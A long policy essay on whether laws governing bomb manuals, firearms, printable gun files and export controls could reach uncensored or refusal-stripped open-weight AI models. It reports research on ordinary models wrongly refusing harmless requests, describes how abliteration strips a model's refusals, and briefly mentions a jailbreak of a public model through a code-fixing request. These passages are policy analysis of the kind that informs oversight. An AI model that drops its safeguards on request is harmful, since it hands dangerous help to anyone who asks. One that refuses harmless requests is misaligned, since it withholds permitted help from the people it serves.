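Reported prosecutions under section 842(p) are few, and intent can be hard to prove. In 2007 a San Diego jury could not agree on a verdict in the trial of Rodney Coronado, an environmental activist who had told an audience how he once built an incendiary device. He later pleaded guilty. Jarrett Smith, a soldier in Kansas, pleaded guilty in 2020 after giving bomb-making information to people online, including an undercover agent who had talked of an attack.

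### *Hit Man* and the hydrogen bomb

Publishers of manuals can also face civil claims. In 1993 a contract killer, James Perry, murdered a woman, her eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. He had closely followed a book called *Hit Man*, and the victims' relatives sued its publisher, Paladin Enterprises. To get a ruling on free speech before any trial, Paladin conceded that it had intended criminals to use the book to plan murders, and that it had assisted Perry. Paladin won in the lower court, but the federal appeals court reversed that decision in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc* (Luttig, 1997), holding that the First Amendment does not protect a publisher whose purpose is to assist a crime. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that the Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal. Paladin settled in 1999 and withdrew the book, though the text still circulates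 online.

Someone who uploads an uncensored model is unlikely to concede what Paladin conceded. Luttig accepted that the First Amendment may protect a publisher who merely foresaw or knew that a reader could misuse the information. He also thought it relevant that a book of instructions for contract killing has a very narrow audience. A general-purpose model has a wide audience, even if it is uncensored. The US Department of Justice suggested that a prosecutor could prove bad intent from a manual's declared purpose or from marketing aimed at criminals. A developer who advertised a model to would-be bombers would therefore be at risk, but the word "uncensored" on a download page is much weaker evidence of intent.

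American law comes closest to controlling information because of its content in the case of nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act restricts data about their design, and the government can ask a court to stop someone from disclosing it. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge in United States v. Progressive accepted that the Act can cover information a private citizen worked out without access to secret documents, and he blocked the article. A newspaper then printed similar material, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article.

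On that judge's reading, the Act might also cover a weapon design generated by a model, though it is unclear whether a court would agree today. In practice, the order against one magazine became pointless once another publisher had the same facts, and an order against one website would be just as ineffective if other sites held copies of the model.

### British law: having the text

Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019 it has also covered viewing such material online. The maximum sentence is 15 years. Prosecutors don't have to show that the accused planned anything or sympathised with terrorists.

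The offence has two limits that keep it from covering every map and chemistry book. One is that the information must, by its very nature, be designed to give practical help to a terrorist, as Jonathan Hall, who became the government's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation in 2019, explains in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025).

The other limit is the defence of "reasonable excuse". The Act gives journalism and academic research as examples, and it also protects people who had no reason to believe that a document contained such information. Once a defendant produces evidence of an excuse, the prosecution must disprove it. In 2009 the House of Lords held that a prisoner who had collected terrorist material to annoy the staff had no reasonable excuse. But in 2017 a jury acquitted Joshua Walker, a former volunteer fighter against Islamic State, who had kept part of *The Anarchist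 Cookbook* after using it for a role-playing game at university.

Police and prosecutors have used section 58 against teenagers. In 2021, a boy from Cornwall who had downloaded a bomb-making manual at 13 admitted possessing and spreading terrorist material, and received a two-year rehabilitation order instead of custody. Police charged Rhianan Rudd at 15 over bomb-making instructions, but prosecutors dropped the case after officials concluded that someone had exploited her. She died in 2022, aged 16. Axel Rudakubana, who at 17 murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, also admitted having an al-Qaeda training manual.

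The Southport case shows why police want a possession offence, which lets them act before an attack. But Hall (2025), in *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack*, writes that many young people view and share terrorist or violent material and only "the tiniest fraction" turn to violence. An offence that requires no bad purpose will catch some of those who never turn to violence.

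### European law: the ingredients

EU Regulation 2019/1148, in force since 2021, restricts explosives precursors, chemicals that can be used to make explosives. Members of the public may not buy, import, possess or use certain precursors above set concentrations, although member states can license people to have some of them. Sellers must check those licences and ask business customers for identification and the intended use. Both sellers and online marketplaces must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours.

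The regulation does not restrict explosives recipes. A separate EU regulation lets authorities order websites to remove terrorist content within an hour, including instructions for making explosives for a terrorist attack.

### Whether these laws worked

There is no sign that any of these laws made manuals scarce. Section 842(p) could hardly have done so, because it permits general publication. Hall (2026), in *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, describes the material that terrorist groups put online as available to all, so a far-right plotter might well use an al-Qaeda manual. The number of terrorism prosecutions in Britain in 2024 was among the highest on record, and most were for "documentary offences" or charges connected with banned groups. But documentary offences can also include spreading propaganda, so it is unclear from the total how many people were charged under section 58.

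It is also unclear how many bombings the manuals caused. FBI figures in a National Academies Press volume show that bombings and attempts in the United States almost doubled from 1,582 in 1990 to 2,989 in 1992, when very few people had used the web. They fell by nearly a fifth in 1995, as the web was spreading. The US Department of Justice admitted that it had no data on how much of the increase, if any, published instructions had caused.

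According to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms, investigators of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings between 1985 and mid-1996 recovered bomb-making literature that suspects had taken from the internet. By comparison, the FBI counted more than 9,700 completed bombings, excluding incendiary ones, from 1990 to 1995 alone. The true number of cases was probably higher than 30, because police never identify some bombers and others used printed books. However, some suspects may have owned the instructions without following them.

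Controls on ingredients ought to work better than controls on guides. A bomb-maker can read in private but usually has to buy something, and the seller can refuse or call the police. But the record is mixed. The bombers who attacked Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017 used homemade explosives, even though an EU regulation on precursors already applied. The EU then tightened its rules, and Britain placed new duties on sellers of precursors and poisons. Plots that fail because someone couldn't buy a chemical rarely become public, so the case for these controls depends more on reasoning about how they work than on measured results.

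### Three acts under three laws

The table shows how each rule applies to a general-purpose uncensored model. Unless an entry mentions a violent plan, the person involved is assumed to have none.

| | Publishing the model | Downloading it | Asking it for bomb instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, section 842(p) | Legal, unless the publisher intends to help a violent crime or knows that a recipient is planning one | Legal | Legal for the user; a company that knowingly answers a would-be bomber may be guilty |
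| UK, section 58 | Probably legal, unless someone has specially adapted the model for terrorism | The same | Probably a crime if the user keeps a usable answer without a reasonable excuse |
| EU, Regulation 2019/1148 | Outside the regulation | Outside the regulation | Outside the regulation until the user obtains a restricted chemical |

A model's large audience complicates the question of its publisher's intent. Someone whose model reaches a million people can be almost certain that one of them will misuse it, and English law can treat a virtually certain result as an intended one. Hall raises this problem when discussing a possible new offence for terrorist chatbots. He considers such a broad rule unacceptable because it would also cover the developer of a word processor. The US Department of Justice likewise concluded that intent has to mean a conscious purpose. Both English and US law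 would treat someone differently if they sent a copy to a friend who had announced a bomb plot.

Hall sees no reason why Britain's section 58 shouldn't apply to a model specially adapted to give attack-planning information, since the program itself would be the useful information. A model trained further on terrorist manuals would fit that description. An abliterated model probably would not, because abliteration removes refusals on every subject and adds no knowledge of attacks. A prosecutor could reply that abliteration still counts as special adaptation, because a terrorist asking about bombs needs only the refusals removed.

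Hall doubted that prosecutors could prove possession of a whole model, because people usually use one hosted on someone else's servers. That obstacle doesn't apply to a local model, which is a complete file on its owner's disk. If a court accepted that section 58 covered an abliterated model, everyone in Britain with a copy would need a reasonable excuse. A university researcher would have a good one, but a hobbyist who wanted a chatbot that didn't moralise would have a weaker one.

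British law is clearest about a model's answers. Hall writes that section 58 covers attack instructions from a model, such as advice on driving a vehicle into people on a bridge, just as it covers instructions from anywhere else. However, the offence of viewing applies to material on the internet, so a person who reads a local model's answer offline and saves nothing might not commit it.

American law has a larger gap, because section 842(p) applies to someone who teaches or distributes. When a user questions a model running on their own computer, no other person takes part, and whoever published the model may have done so months earlier and never heard of the user. Hall finds a similar gap in the British offence of receiving terrorist training, which requires another person to provide the training.

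If a customer tells a hosted service that he wants to blow up an office and the service sends instructions, the company has arguably distributed them to a person who has declared his intent. But it is uncertain whether a company "knows" about a message that no employee has read. Its position would be worse if a filter had flagged the conversation and staff had looked at it. A rule based on knowledge therefore gives companies a reason not to look at conversations, and some hosts of uncensored models already promise to keep no records.

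### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks down

The comparison is most convincing for a model's output. A person who gets a correct recipe from a model has the same information as someone who buys a manual. Computer Weekly quotes Hall as saying a suitable chatbot "could dispense with the need to download online instructional material". Police would then lose useful evidence, since they can find a downloaded manual on a suspect's computer but may find no trace of an unsaved answer.

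A model's weights are much less like a manual than the answer they produce, because nobody can open the file and read a recipe in it. A supporter of restrictions could reply that form shouldn't matter, because an encrypted manual is still a manual. That reply is persuasive for a model built to plan attacks. Applied to general models, though, it would treat almost any capable model as a manual, including one that refuses, because the weights contain enough chemistry to produce some answer about explosives.

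A manual also has fixed contents that a jury can read, whereas a model's answers vary with the wording of the question, and some are wrong. Prosecutors could put the same questions to the model many times and present the results, but it would be hard to decide which results should bring a model under the law. Hadley's tests showed how much a claim to be doing research can change a model's answers, so a legal definition based on what a model will say under some wording would include many ordinary models.

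Most people use a general model for harmless things, which makes it look more like an encyclopaedia than a bomb manual. Feinstein told the Senate that she did not want to ban the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, even though it contains information about explosives. The best reply to this comparison is that an uncensored model has a close substitute. Someone who loses access to it can still use an ordinary model for letters and homework, so a fair comparison should include only the answers that only the uncensored model gives. Many of those are lawful and useful, but they are a much smaller benefit than the whole encyclopaedia.

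Most people who buy hydrogen peroxide want to bleach or clean something, yet EU rules keep stronger solutions from the general public. Their innocent purpose is a good reason not to treat these buyers as criminals, but it doesn't rule out a licence or a check at the point of sale. In this respect a model is more like an ingredient than a recipe. But a bomb-maker who runs out of a chemical has to go back to a seller, whereas one downloaded model can answer any number of questions and be copied for any number of friends.

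Manuals can encourage as well as instruct. *Hit Man* promised readers a new self-assurance after their first murder. The law treats encouragement more leniently than instruction. Under the Supreme Court's 1969 decision in Brandenburg v. Ohio, American governments can punish advocacy of crime only if the speaker means to provoke imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. In Britain, Hall found that terrorism law generally does not restrict a private conversation in which a chatbot radicalises its user, unless the user starts preparing an attack or keeps instructions. He knew of one related case, that of Jaswant Singh Chail, whose chatbot played his girlfriend. Hall saw little evidence of an existing problem that needed a new law, but he thought acting early might have some benefit because isolated people, including children, could be vulnerable.

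The comparison works worst for hacking, where the evidence of danger is strongest. Section 842(p) covers physical weapons, so it would not apply to a model that writes a browser exploit. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 fits better, because it makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or obtain a program for use in hacking offences. Hall suggests a similar offence for AI designed to stir up racial or religious hatred. The ban on possessing AI tools that was before Parliament in March 2026 covered only generators of child sexual abuse images, according to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Online Safety Act 2.0* (2026). These offences treat a program as a tool and depend on what someone designed or intended it to do, so they would often not cover a general-purpose model with its refusals removed either.

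## Can a model be treated like a weapon?

Gun laws seldom depend on what anyone intends, unlike the American law on bomb manuals. They set in advance who may own a gun, who may sell one and which kinds are banned, which is much of why they appeal to people who want to restrict uncensored models. A government could apply most of the same rules to a hosted model, because a company controls it, but they work badly for a local model, because someone who gives away a copy still has the original.

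### The parts of gun control and their equivalents

The table lists the main parts of American gun control. Many states add their own rules, and federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether the age limit for handguns is constitutional.

| Part | How it works for guns | Equivalent for a model | Who could carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | Licensed dealers may not sell a handgun to anyone under 21, or a rifle to anyone under 18 | No uncensored models for minors | Hosted services; hosting sites, for the first download only |
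| Licensed sellers | Dealers need a federal licence and must record their sales | A licence to host or distribute models | The same companies, but not a person who passes on a file |
| Background check | The dealer checks the buyer's name against records of convictions and other disqualifications | An identity check and a list of barred users | Hosted services, if somebody compiled the list |
| Serial number | The number links a gun to its maker and first retail buyer | A hidden mark in the weights | Developers, or hosting sites that mark each download |
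| Safe storage | Many states penalise owners who leave a gun where a child can get it | A password on the computer or the file | Parents and other owners |
| Ban on some types | Civilians may not buy a machine gun made after May 1986 | A ban on models that are too capable or refuse too little | Developers and hosts, once a legislature defines the type |

A company that hosts a model is better placed than a gun shop to stop misuse, because a dealer usually sees the buyer once, while the company can cut off a customer who passed the check and later asked how to poison a reservoir. Lee, whose draft declaration would govern some models as weapons, also recommends filtered services instead of raw downloads.

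Background checks on gun buyers would be hard to copy for language models. The FBI can tell a dealer whom to refuse because it can check records of people whom courts have convicted or committed to psychiatric hospitals. No public body keeps a list of people who shouldn't have a language model, and it isn't obvious who would belong on one. A ban on people with criminal records would exclude many harmless users but not an angry sixteen-year-old who has never been arrested.

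A serial number is much less useful on an AI model if every copy is the same. Police who recover a pistol can trace it from the manufacturer to a shop and a buyer because no other pistol has its number. A fingerprint in a published model would identify only the developer, whose name is usually on the download page. A hosting site could give each downloader a slightly different copy, so that a leaked file could be traced to one account. Investigators would still have to find the file, and later changes to the weights might erase the fingerprint.

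A law that bans one type of weapon or model needs a test for what counts as that type. A machine gun is a gun that fires more than one shot with a single pull of the trigger, which an examiner can check at a firing range. An uncensored model is harder to define because refusal is a matter of degree. In Sokhansanj's tests, even unaltered models answered about a fifth of the unsafe requests. A legislature would therefore have to choose a list of questions and the percentage a model must refuse, and developers would train their models to pass that list.

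### Why copying matters so much

Making a gun costs money, and someone who sells a gun no longer has it. The law can regulate each transfer, and each gun the police seize leaves one fewer in circulation. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so police who seize a laptop remove only one copy of a file that may exist on thousands of other computers.

Suppose a check turns away 95 of every 100 unsuitable buyers. If they want guns, five get one, and none of the five can arm somebody else without giving up that gun or buying another. If they want a model, any one of the five can post the file that evening and supply the other 95. A check on gun buyers is useful roughly in proportion to the number it stops, but a check on downloads can lose most of its effect after one leak. It still deters some people, because the 95 have to learn that the copy exists and look for it, and some of them won't bother.

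A weapons law can depend heavily on scarcity, as the US machine-gun ban does. In 1986, Congress let civilians keep and trade machine guns that were already registered but banned civilian ownership of new ones. The legal supply could only shrink, and a machine gun now typically costs tens of thousands of dollars. If Congress applied the same rule to uncensored models, existing owners could quickly make more copies, and the models would remain free.

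### Whether age limits and locked guns work

*The Science of Gun Policy*, a review of gun-law studies by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gives its highest rating to the evidence that child-access prevention laws reduce gun suicides and accidental shootings among young people. These laws, the storage rules in the table, make an adult liable for leaving a gun within a child's reach. RAND also finds some evidence that higher minimum ages for buying guns reduce gun suicides among young people.

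The effects of child-access laws are moderate. In a 2004 paper in the medical journal JAMA, Daniel Webster and colleagues compared American states from 1976 to 2001 and estimated that these laws lowered the annual suicide rate among 14- to 17-year-olds by 8.3 percent, from a projected 6.51 deaths per 100,000 to 5.97. They found no statistically significant effect from minimum ages for buying or possessing a gun. A 2020 study linked laws against negligent storage to about 13 percent fewer gun deaths among children under 15.

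The contrast between storage laws and purchase ages makes sense if teenagers mostly use a gun that is already in the house. Locking up that gun then keeps it from a child who can't easily get another, and it also imposes a delay during which a crisis may pass. The first benefit depends entirely on guns being hard for a child to get. If a parent puts a password on an uncensored model, the child can still download the same file for free, so that benefit would largely disappear.

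The delay depends less on scarcity, so some of it might carry over to models. A fifteen-year-old who has to search for an hour may lose interest, but a two-minute search would deter hardly anyone. No study separates the two effects for guns, so the 8.3 percent can't serve as a forecast for models. The gun evidence also mainly concerns suicide and accidents, not planned attacks. If it supports any restriction on models, it supports keeping them from distressed or impulsive teenagers, who are endangered more by a model's encouragement than by its technical help.

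### Files for printed guns

The closest precedent for a downloadable model is a downloadable gun design. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company that Cody Wilson co-founded, published files for printing the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Within days the State Department told the company to take the files down while officials decided whether posting them counted as exporting weapons data. The company complied, but people had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times, and copies soon appeared on file-sharing sites.

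Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued in 2015 and lost the early rulings. The Trump administration settled in 2018, agreeing to let the company publish and to pay nearly $40,000 of its legal costs. Several states sued to stop the settlement, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked it on 31 July, one day before the planned release.

Responsibility for most of these files later moved from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The states fought that change too, until a federal appeals court let it go ahead in 2021. Since then, posting ready-to-print gun files on the open internet has generally required an export licence.

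New Jersey meanwhile acted on its own. Defense Distributed's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026), a Supreme Court filing, reprints an appeals court's account. In July 2018 the state's attorney general threatened to sue unless the company stopped publishing the files for New Jersey residents. The company removed the files from its website and, from August to November, mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. That November the legislature made it a crime to distribute, to anyone in New Jersey without a manufacturer's licence, digital instructions that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun or gun part.

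The offence does not depend on what the recipient plans to do. New Jersey raised it from a third-degree to a second-degree crime in 2022, according to Josh C in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*. Second-degree crimes in the state usually carry five to ten years in prison.

The company put its files back online in 2020. It now screens visitors and refuses people outside the United States, as well as people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. A location and licence check on a model-hosting site would work in roughly the same way. The check controls only the first transfer from the company's own server, not what a customer in Pennsylvania does with the file afterwards or whether other sites carry the same designs.

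### What the courts have decided so far

Defense Distributed challenged the New Jersey law, and on 12 February 2026 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of its case. The judges accepted that computer code can be speech but refused to assume that it always is. Anyone claiming protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), in a University of Richmond law journal, identifies five factors in the court's test, including the kind of code, its purpose and whether a person or a machine receives it.

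*In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier*, by the gun-control group Everytown Law, presents the ruling as clearing the way for restrictions. Josh C, who edits a firearms website, says the court decided only that this complaint contained too little detail about these files. The opinion supports the narrower reading, because the lower court had invited the company to add facts about its code and the company chose to keep its complaint as written.

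In August the company asked the Supreme Court to take the case. By late September the court had told New Jersey to respond, according to *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026). The justices may still decline to hear the case, and the state law remains in force while they decide.

The appeals court also rejected the company's argument that the phrase "may be used to" in New Jersey's law was too vague. It reasoned that whether a file can program a printer to make a gun part is a question of fact, which a jury can decide with the help of experts. The wording is workable for gun files because they do little except make guns. If a legislature borrowed it to ban any file that may be used to produce instructions for a bomb, the ban would cover nearly every capable model, as would a law that treated weights as a manual.

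### Moving the control to the printer

Other states have passed or proposed their own laws. Delaware made sharing printable gun files a crime in 2021, and California allows lawsuits against people who distribute the files to unlicensed makers.

Some recent proposals target the 3D printer instead of the file. In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed that 3D printers sold in the state include technology to block the printing of guns. Legislators in Washington State and California introduced similar bills. Typically, software would compare each design with a library of known gun parts and refuse to print a match. Critics object that many gun parts are plain tubes, blocks and springs, so the software would either miss altered designs or refuse harmless ones.

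Suppliers of raw material also face pressure. San Diego County has sued a manufacturer of filament, the plastic that 3D printers melt, over marketing that allegedly tied it to printed guns (Edwards, 2026, *San Diego County Sues Filament Maker Over Its 2A Ties*).

These measures exist because attempts to make the files scarce failed. More than 13 years after the State Department's letter, the original company still distributes designs, and newer designs are far more capable than the Liberator. In 2020 a designer released plans for the FGC-9, a semi-automatic carbine that needs no commercial gun parts, and rebels in Myanmar have since made and used it. File restrictions may still have reduced casual printing, particularly in New Jersey, but no one seems to have reliably measured how many people they deterred.

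Governments can intervene at several physical points with printed guns, because making and firing one takes a printer, plastic, usually some metal parts, and ammunition. A local model needs only a computer, which its owner probably has for other reasons. The equivalent of a printer that blocks gun designs would be a laptop that checked every model before running it and blocked those on a list. Altered models could get past that check, as altered gun designs can with a printer, and the check would have to run on machines that people use for almost everything.

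### Export controls on weights

Export law is the other way to treat a model as a weapon. It covers sensitive technology as well as arms, and "export" can include sending a file or showing controlled technology to a foreigner. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration used export law to control model weights.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to anyone in another country. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, argued that a model with the right training data could give non-experts protocols and troubleshooting advice for chemical or biological weapons. It also feared that weights stored abroad, even with a trustworthy company in an allied country, might be stolen or diverted to a hostile country.

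The rule covered models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Officials would normally have refused licences, except for a list of favoured countries such as Australia, Canada and France, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a law firm's summary.

The new rule exempted published weights, whatever their size, just as export law has long exempted most software and technology that anyone can obtain and pass on freely. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best published one, since a foreign buyer could download something better. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen models all qualified automatically, and calls the rule largely symbolic. That is accurate for uncensored models, because nearly all of them descend from published weights. But it is too harsh given the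 rule's aim, which was to stop rival states from acquiring weights that American companies had kept private.

The exemption for published material is a policy choice, and officials have already made an exception to it by requiring a licence to post printable gun files, even though anyone could download them. The Commerce Department could try to write a similar exception for the weights of powerful models. That exception would bind American developers and uploaders, but a Chinese company such as Z.ai could still publish its models from China, and copies already on foreign computers would stay there.

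The 2025 rule never took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) told enforcement staff to ignore it and said it would have stifled innovation. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the rule only in November 2026. The new rule concentrates on advanced chips and on foreign data centres that rent out computing power to customers including Chinese companies.

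### The Fable and Mythos order

In June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was public and had more safeguards, while only selected partners could use Mythos 5. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) calls this the first export-control measure to target specific AI models.

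The order arrived on a Friday evening, three days after the launch. It barred every foreign national from using either model without a licence, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The cause was a jailbreak. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that a researcher at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive told the government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest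 in saying so, but the government had not published contrary evidence.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it dropped the licence requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic promised to tell the government about any malicious use it found, to watch for security risks and address them, and to contribute to standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

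The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had concluded in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would grant the power that the order depended on. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

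The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises the central objection that a user who sends a question and gets an answer never sees the weights. Handing over the weights probably would count as releasing technology. Export law therefore applies most clearly to a file of weights, but its ordinary exemption covers that file once a developer has published it.

In practice the order worked within hours, because Anthropic ran the service and could turn it off. Weapons law is effective when the object is scarce and its holders are known, and both were true here. The government could not have shut down an abliterated model on a hundred thousand laptops. Reddie finds it ironic that open-weight models have so far escaped export limits because nobody can contain them after publication. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*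 that such controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, would give the Department of Homeland Security a permanent power to order a developer to slow, limit or stop a model that could cause catastrophic harm. Ignoring a shutdown order would carry a penalty of up to $20 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). A developer could shut down the copies on its own servers, but not copies that other people have downloaded. The bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. A hobbyist who removes a model's refusals at home and uploads the result would fall far below both thresholds.

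## Who would lose by restriction, and does free-speech law allow it?

A rule broad enough to cover a hobbyist who removes a model's refusals at home would also cover people with lawful reasons to use such a model. In the United States, the rule would also face a free-speech challenge, and the courts have not settled whether a model's weights or replies count as speech.

### Lawful reasons to want a model that answers

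Companies pay security testers to attack their networks before criminals do. Testers need phishing emails and attack code that work, so their requests to a model look just like a criminal's. Noam Schwartz, who runs the security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails help with security research and catching criminals, according to Michigan Public. Samuel Hunter of NCITE said the police might use such a model to simulate a terrorist attack. His centre's demonstrations for Congress also depended on abliterated models.

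People who build content filters have a similar need. A filter that spots terrorist recruitment messages learns from many examples, and a model that refuses to write such messages can't supply them.

Eric Hartford, a developer who publishes uncensored models, says in his 2023 essay *Uncensored Models* that a novelist may need characters who torture and murder, as in *Game of Thrones*, and that many models won't help to write them. He also defends erotic role-play, which he calls a legal use whether or not others approve, and curiosity, since wanting to know how a bomb works is very different from building one.

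Medical and sexual questions can also sound worse than they are. Someone who takes illegal drugs may want to know which combinations kill, and a worried parent may ask how many painkillers are dangerous for a child. A cautious model may respond to either with a helpline number.

Some people would rather not put such questions to a company that keeps records. An ordinary open-weight model run locally on a laptop gives them as much privacy as an uncensored one. Removing the refusals helps only with questions the ordinary model would decline.

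### How often ordinary models refuse harmless requests

Measured rates of wrongful refusal vary widely with the questions asked. XSTest, a test that Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, includes 250 harmless questions, many of which sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). Meta's Llama 2, running with the instructions Meta had supplied, fully refused 38 percent of them. In January 2025, Anthropic estimated that a new set of filters raised the refusal rate on a sample of its ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

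XSTest's questions are designed to provoke mistakes, while ordinary traffic is mostly emails, homework and code. A crime novelist's experience is probably closer to the first figure. Both figures are too old to describe the models of late 2026. In Hadley's more recent tests, models failed to answer most of his requests even when the stated reason was research, which suggests that people who study terrorism still have trouble getting answers.

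Some wrongful refusals come directly from the training data. Hartford reproduces an example from the training data for the model WizardLM, in which a user asks for help with a word puzzle about a spy who hides "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations. The reply in the data is a refusal to assist with espionage.

### Would licences solve the problem?

A government could restrict uncensored models and still let verified professionals use them, much as Wybitul proposes for dual-use questions. Anthropic did something similar when it let selected organisations search for vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. This would work well for a large security firm, a police force or a university laboratory, which can prove who they are and manage some paperwork.

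Hosted access works less well for professionals who need the weights. Fafuła could compare original and abliterated models only because altered copies were available. A security tester may also have promised a client not to send details of unfixed flaws to any outside company, which rules out a hosted model. A licence could allow downloads, but then any licensee could leak the weights.

Licences would not help novelists or worried parents, who have no professional status to verify. Developers could help them by training ordinary models to write murder scenes and discuss drugs and sex frankly, while still refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent. That would meet much of the lawful demand for uncensored models. People who are curious about weapons would still lose out, but their loss is easier to justify than the parents'.

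### Who decides what people may ask

Hartford's broader complaint is that one company's decisions about what to refuse spread to other developers' models. When he wrote, many developers trained open-weight chatbots on text from ChatGPT, including its refusals, which he thought reflected American popular culture and a liberal bias. In his view, Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve their own model, and building one requires starting from a model without somebody else's refusals.

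That argument is weaker now in one respect, because people can choose among open-weight models from several countries. But Chinese developers train theirs to avoid subjects that the Chinese government censors. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it retrained to discuss such subjects, including the Tiananmen Square massacre. A law against removing refusals on any subject would also ban R1 1776.

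Hartford also argues from ownership. He writes that his toaster toasts when he wants it to, and that a model on his own computer should likewise answer him without arguing. Owners do accept some built-in restrictions, such as those that stop Photoshop and many photocopiers from reproducing banknotes, but these cover one kind of object and rarely get in anyone's way. Hartford still thinks popular public chatbots should resist questions about bombs. This puts him closer to Miessler than his ownership argument suggests, because both are concerned with what most people use by default.

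Weidmann, who makes software for removing AI models' refusals, told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. He also fears that limiting unrestricted models to the powerful "will lock in power structure forever". He is working to keep his software available in case hosting sites take down models that have had their refusals removed.

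Some evidence supports the first half of that claim. Developers can run their own models without safeguards, and the scientists who tested novices in a laboratory were able to have the safety classifiers switched off. A licensing scheme would formalise this kind of privilege, so it wouldn't resolve Weidmann's objection.

The second half is more doubtful. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, argue that open-weight models are not the cure-all for democratising AI that enthusiasts claim. The full GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, so whoever owns the most hardware keeps an advantage. A model that refuses to explain how to make bombs can still write software and analyse documents, which probably matter far more to the balance of power.

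Weidmann's argument is therefore stronger against limits on open-weight models in general than against limits on altered copies. But anyone can alter an open-weight model, so a government determined to prevent altered copies would have to prevent the release of the originals. Powerful companies also want open models. The industry letter of July 2026 opposed "premature restrictions on open models" on the ground that they would stifle competition, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. Microsoft, Meta and Palantir were among the first 25 signatories, and OpenAI and Google soon joined them.

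Another objection is that the law should punish crimes rather than restrict tools. *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026), by the American free-speech group FIRE, argues that fraud is fraud whether someone uses a pen or a keyboard, and that existing law already covers it. Punishment afterwards is a reasonable way to deal with most fraud, but it does little to deter an attacker who expects to die, and it comes too late if an attack kills thousands.

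### Are a model's weights speech?

The First Amendment bars American governments from abridging the freedom of speech. Courts first decide whether the restricted activity counts as speech, and then how good a reason the government needs for restricting it.

The idea that software is speech owes much to Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. Export rules required him to get a licence before publishing it. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in his favour because cryptographers use source code (the form of a program that people can read) to express ideas to one another. The judges expressed no opinion on object code, the form that a computer runs. The ruling has no legal force, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government then settled, letting Bernstein publish.

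A year later, in Junger v. Daley, the Sixth Circuit went further and held that the First Amendment protects source code in general. A professor had wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), its ruling on printable guns, the Third Circuit rejected the comparison between code and a musical score because code can carry out a task and a score can't. The court cited the law professor Orin Kerr's example that robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a right to do it. It also cited an older case that treated an aeronautical chart as a product, like a compass, but a book about mushrooms as pure expression.

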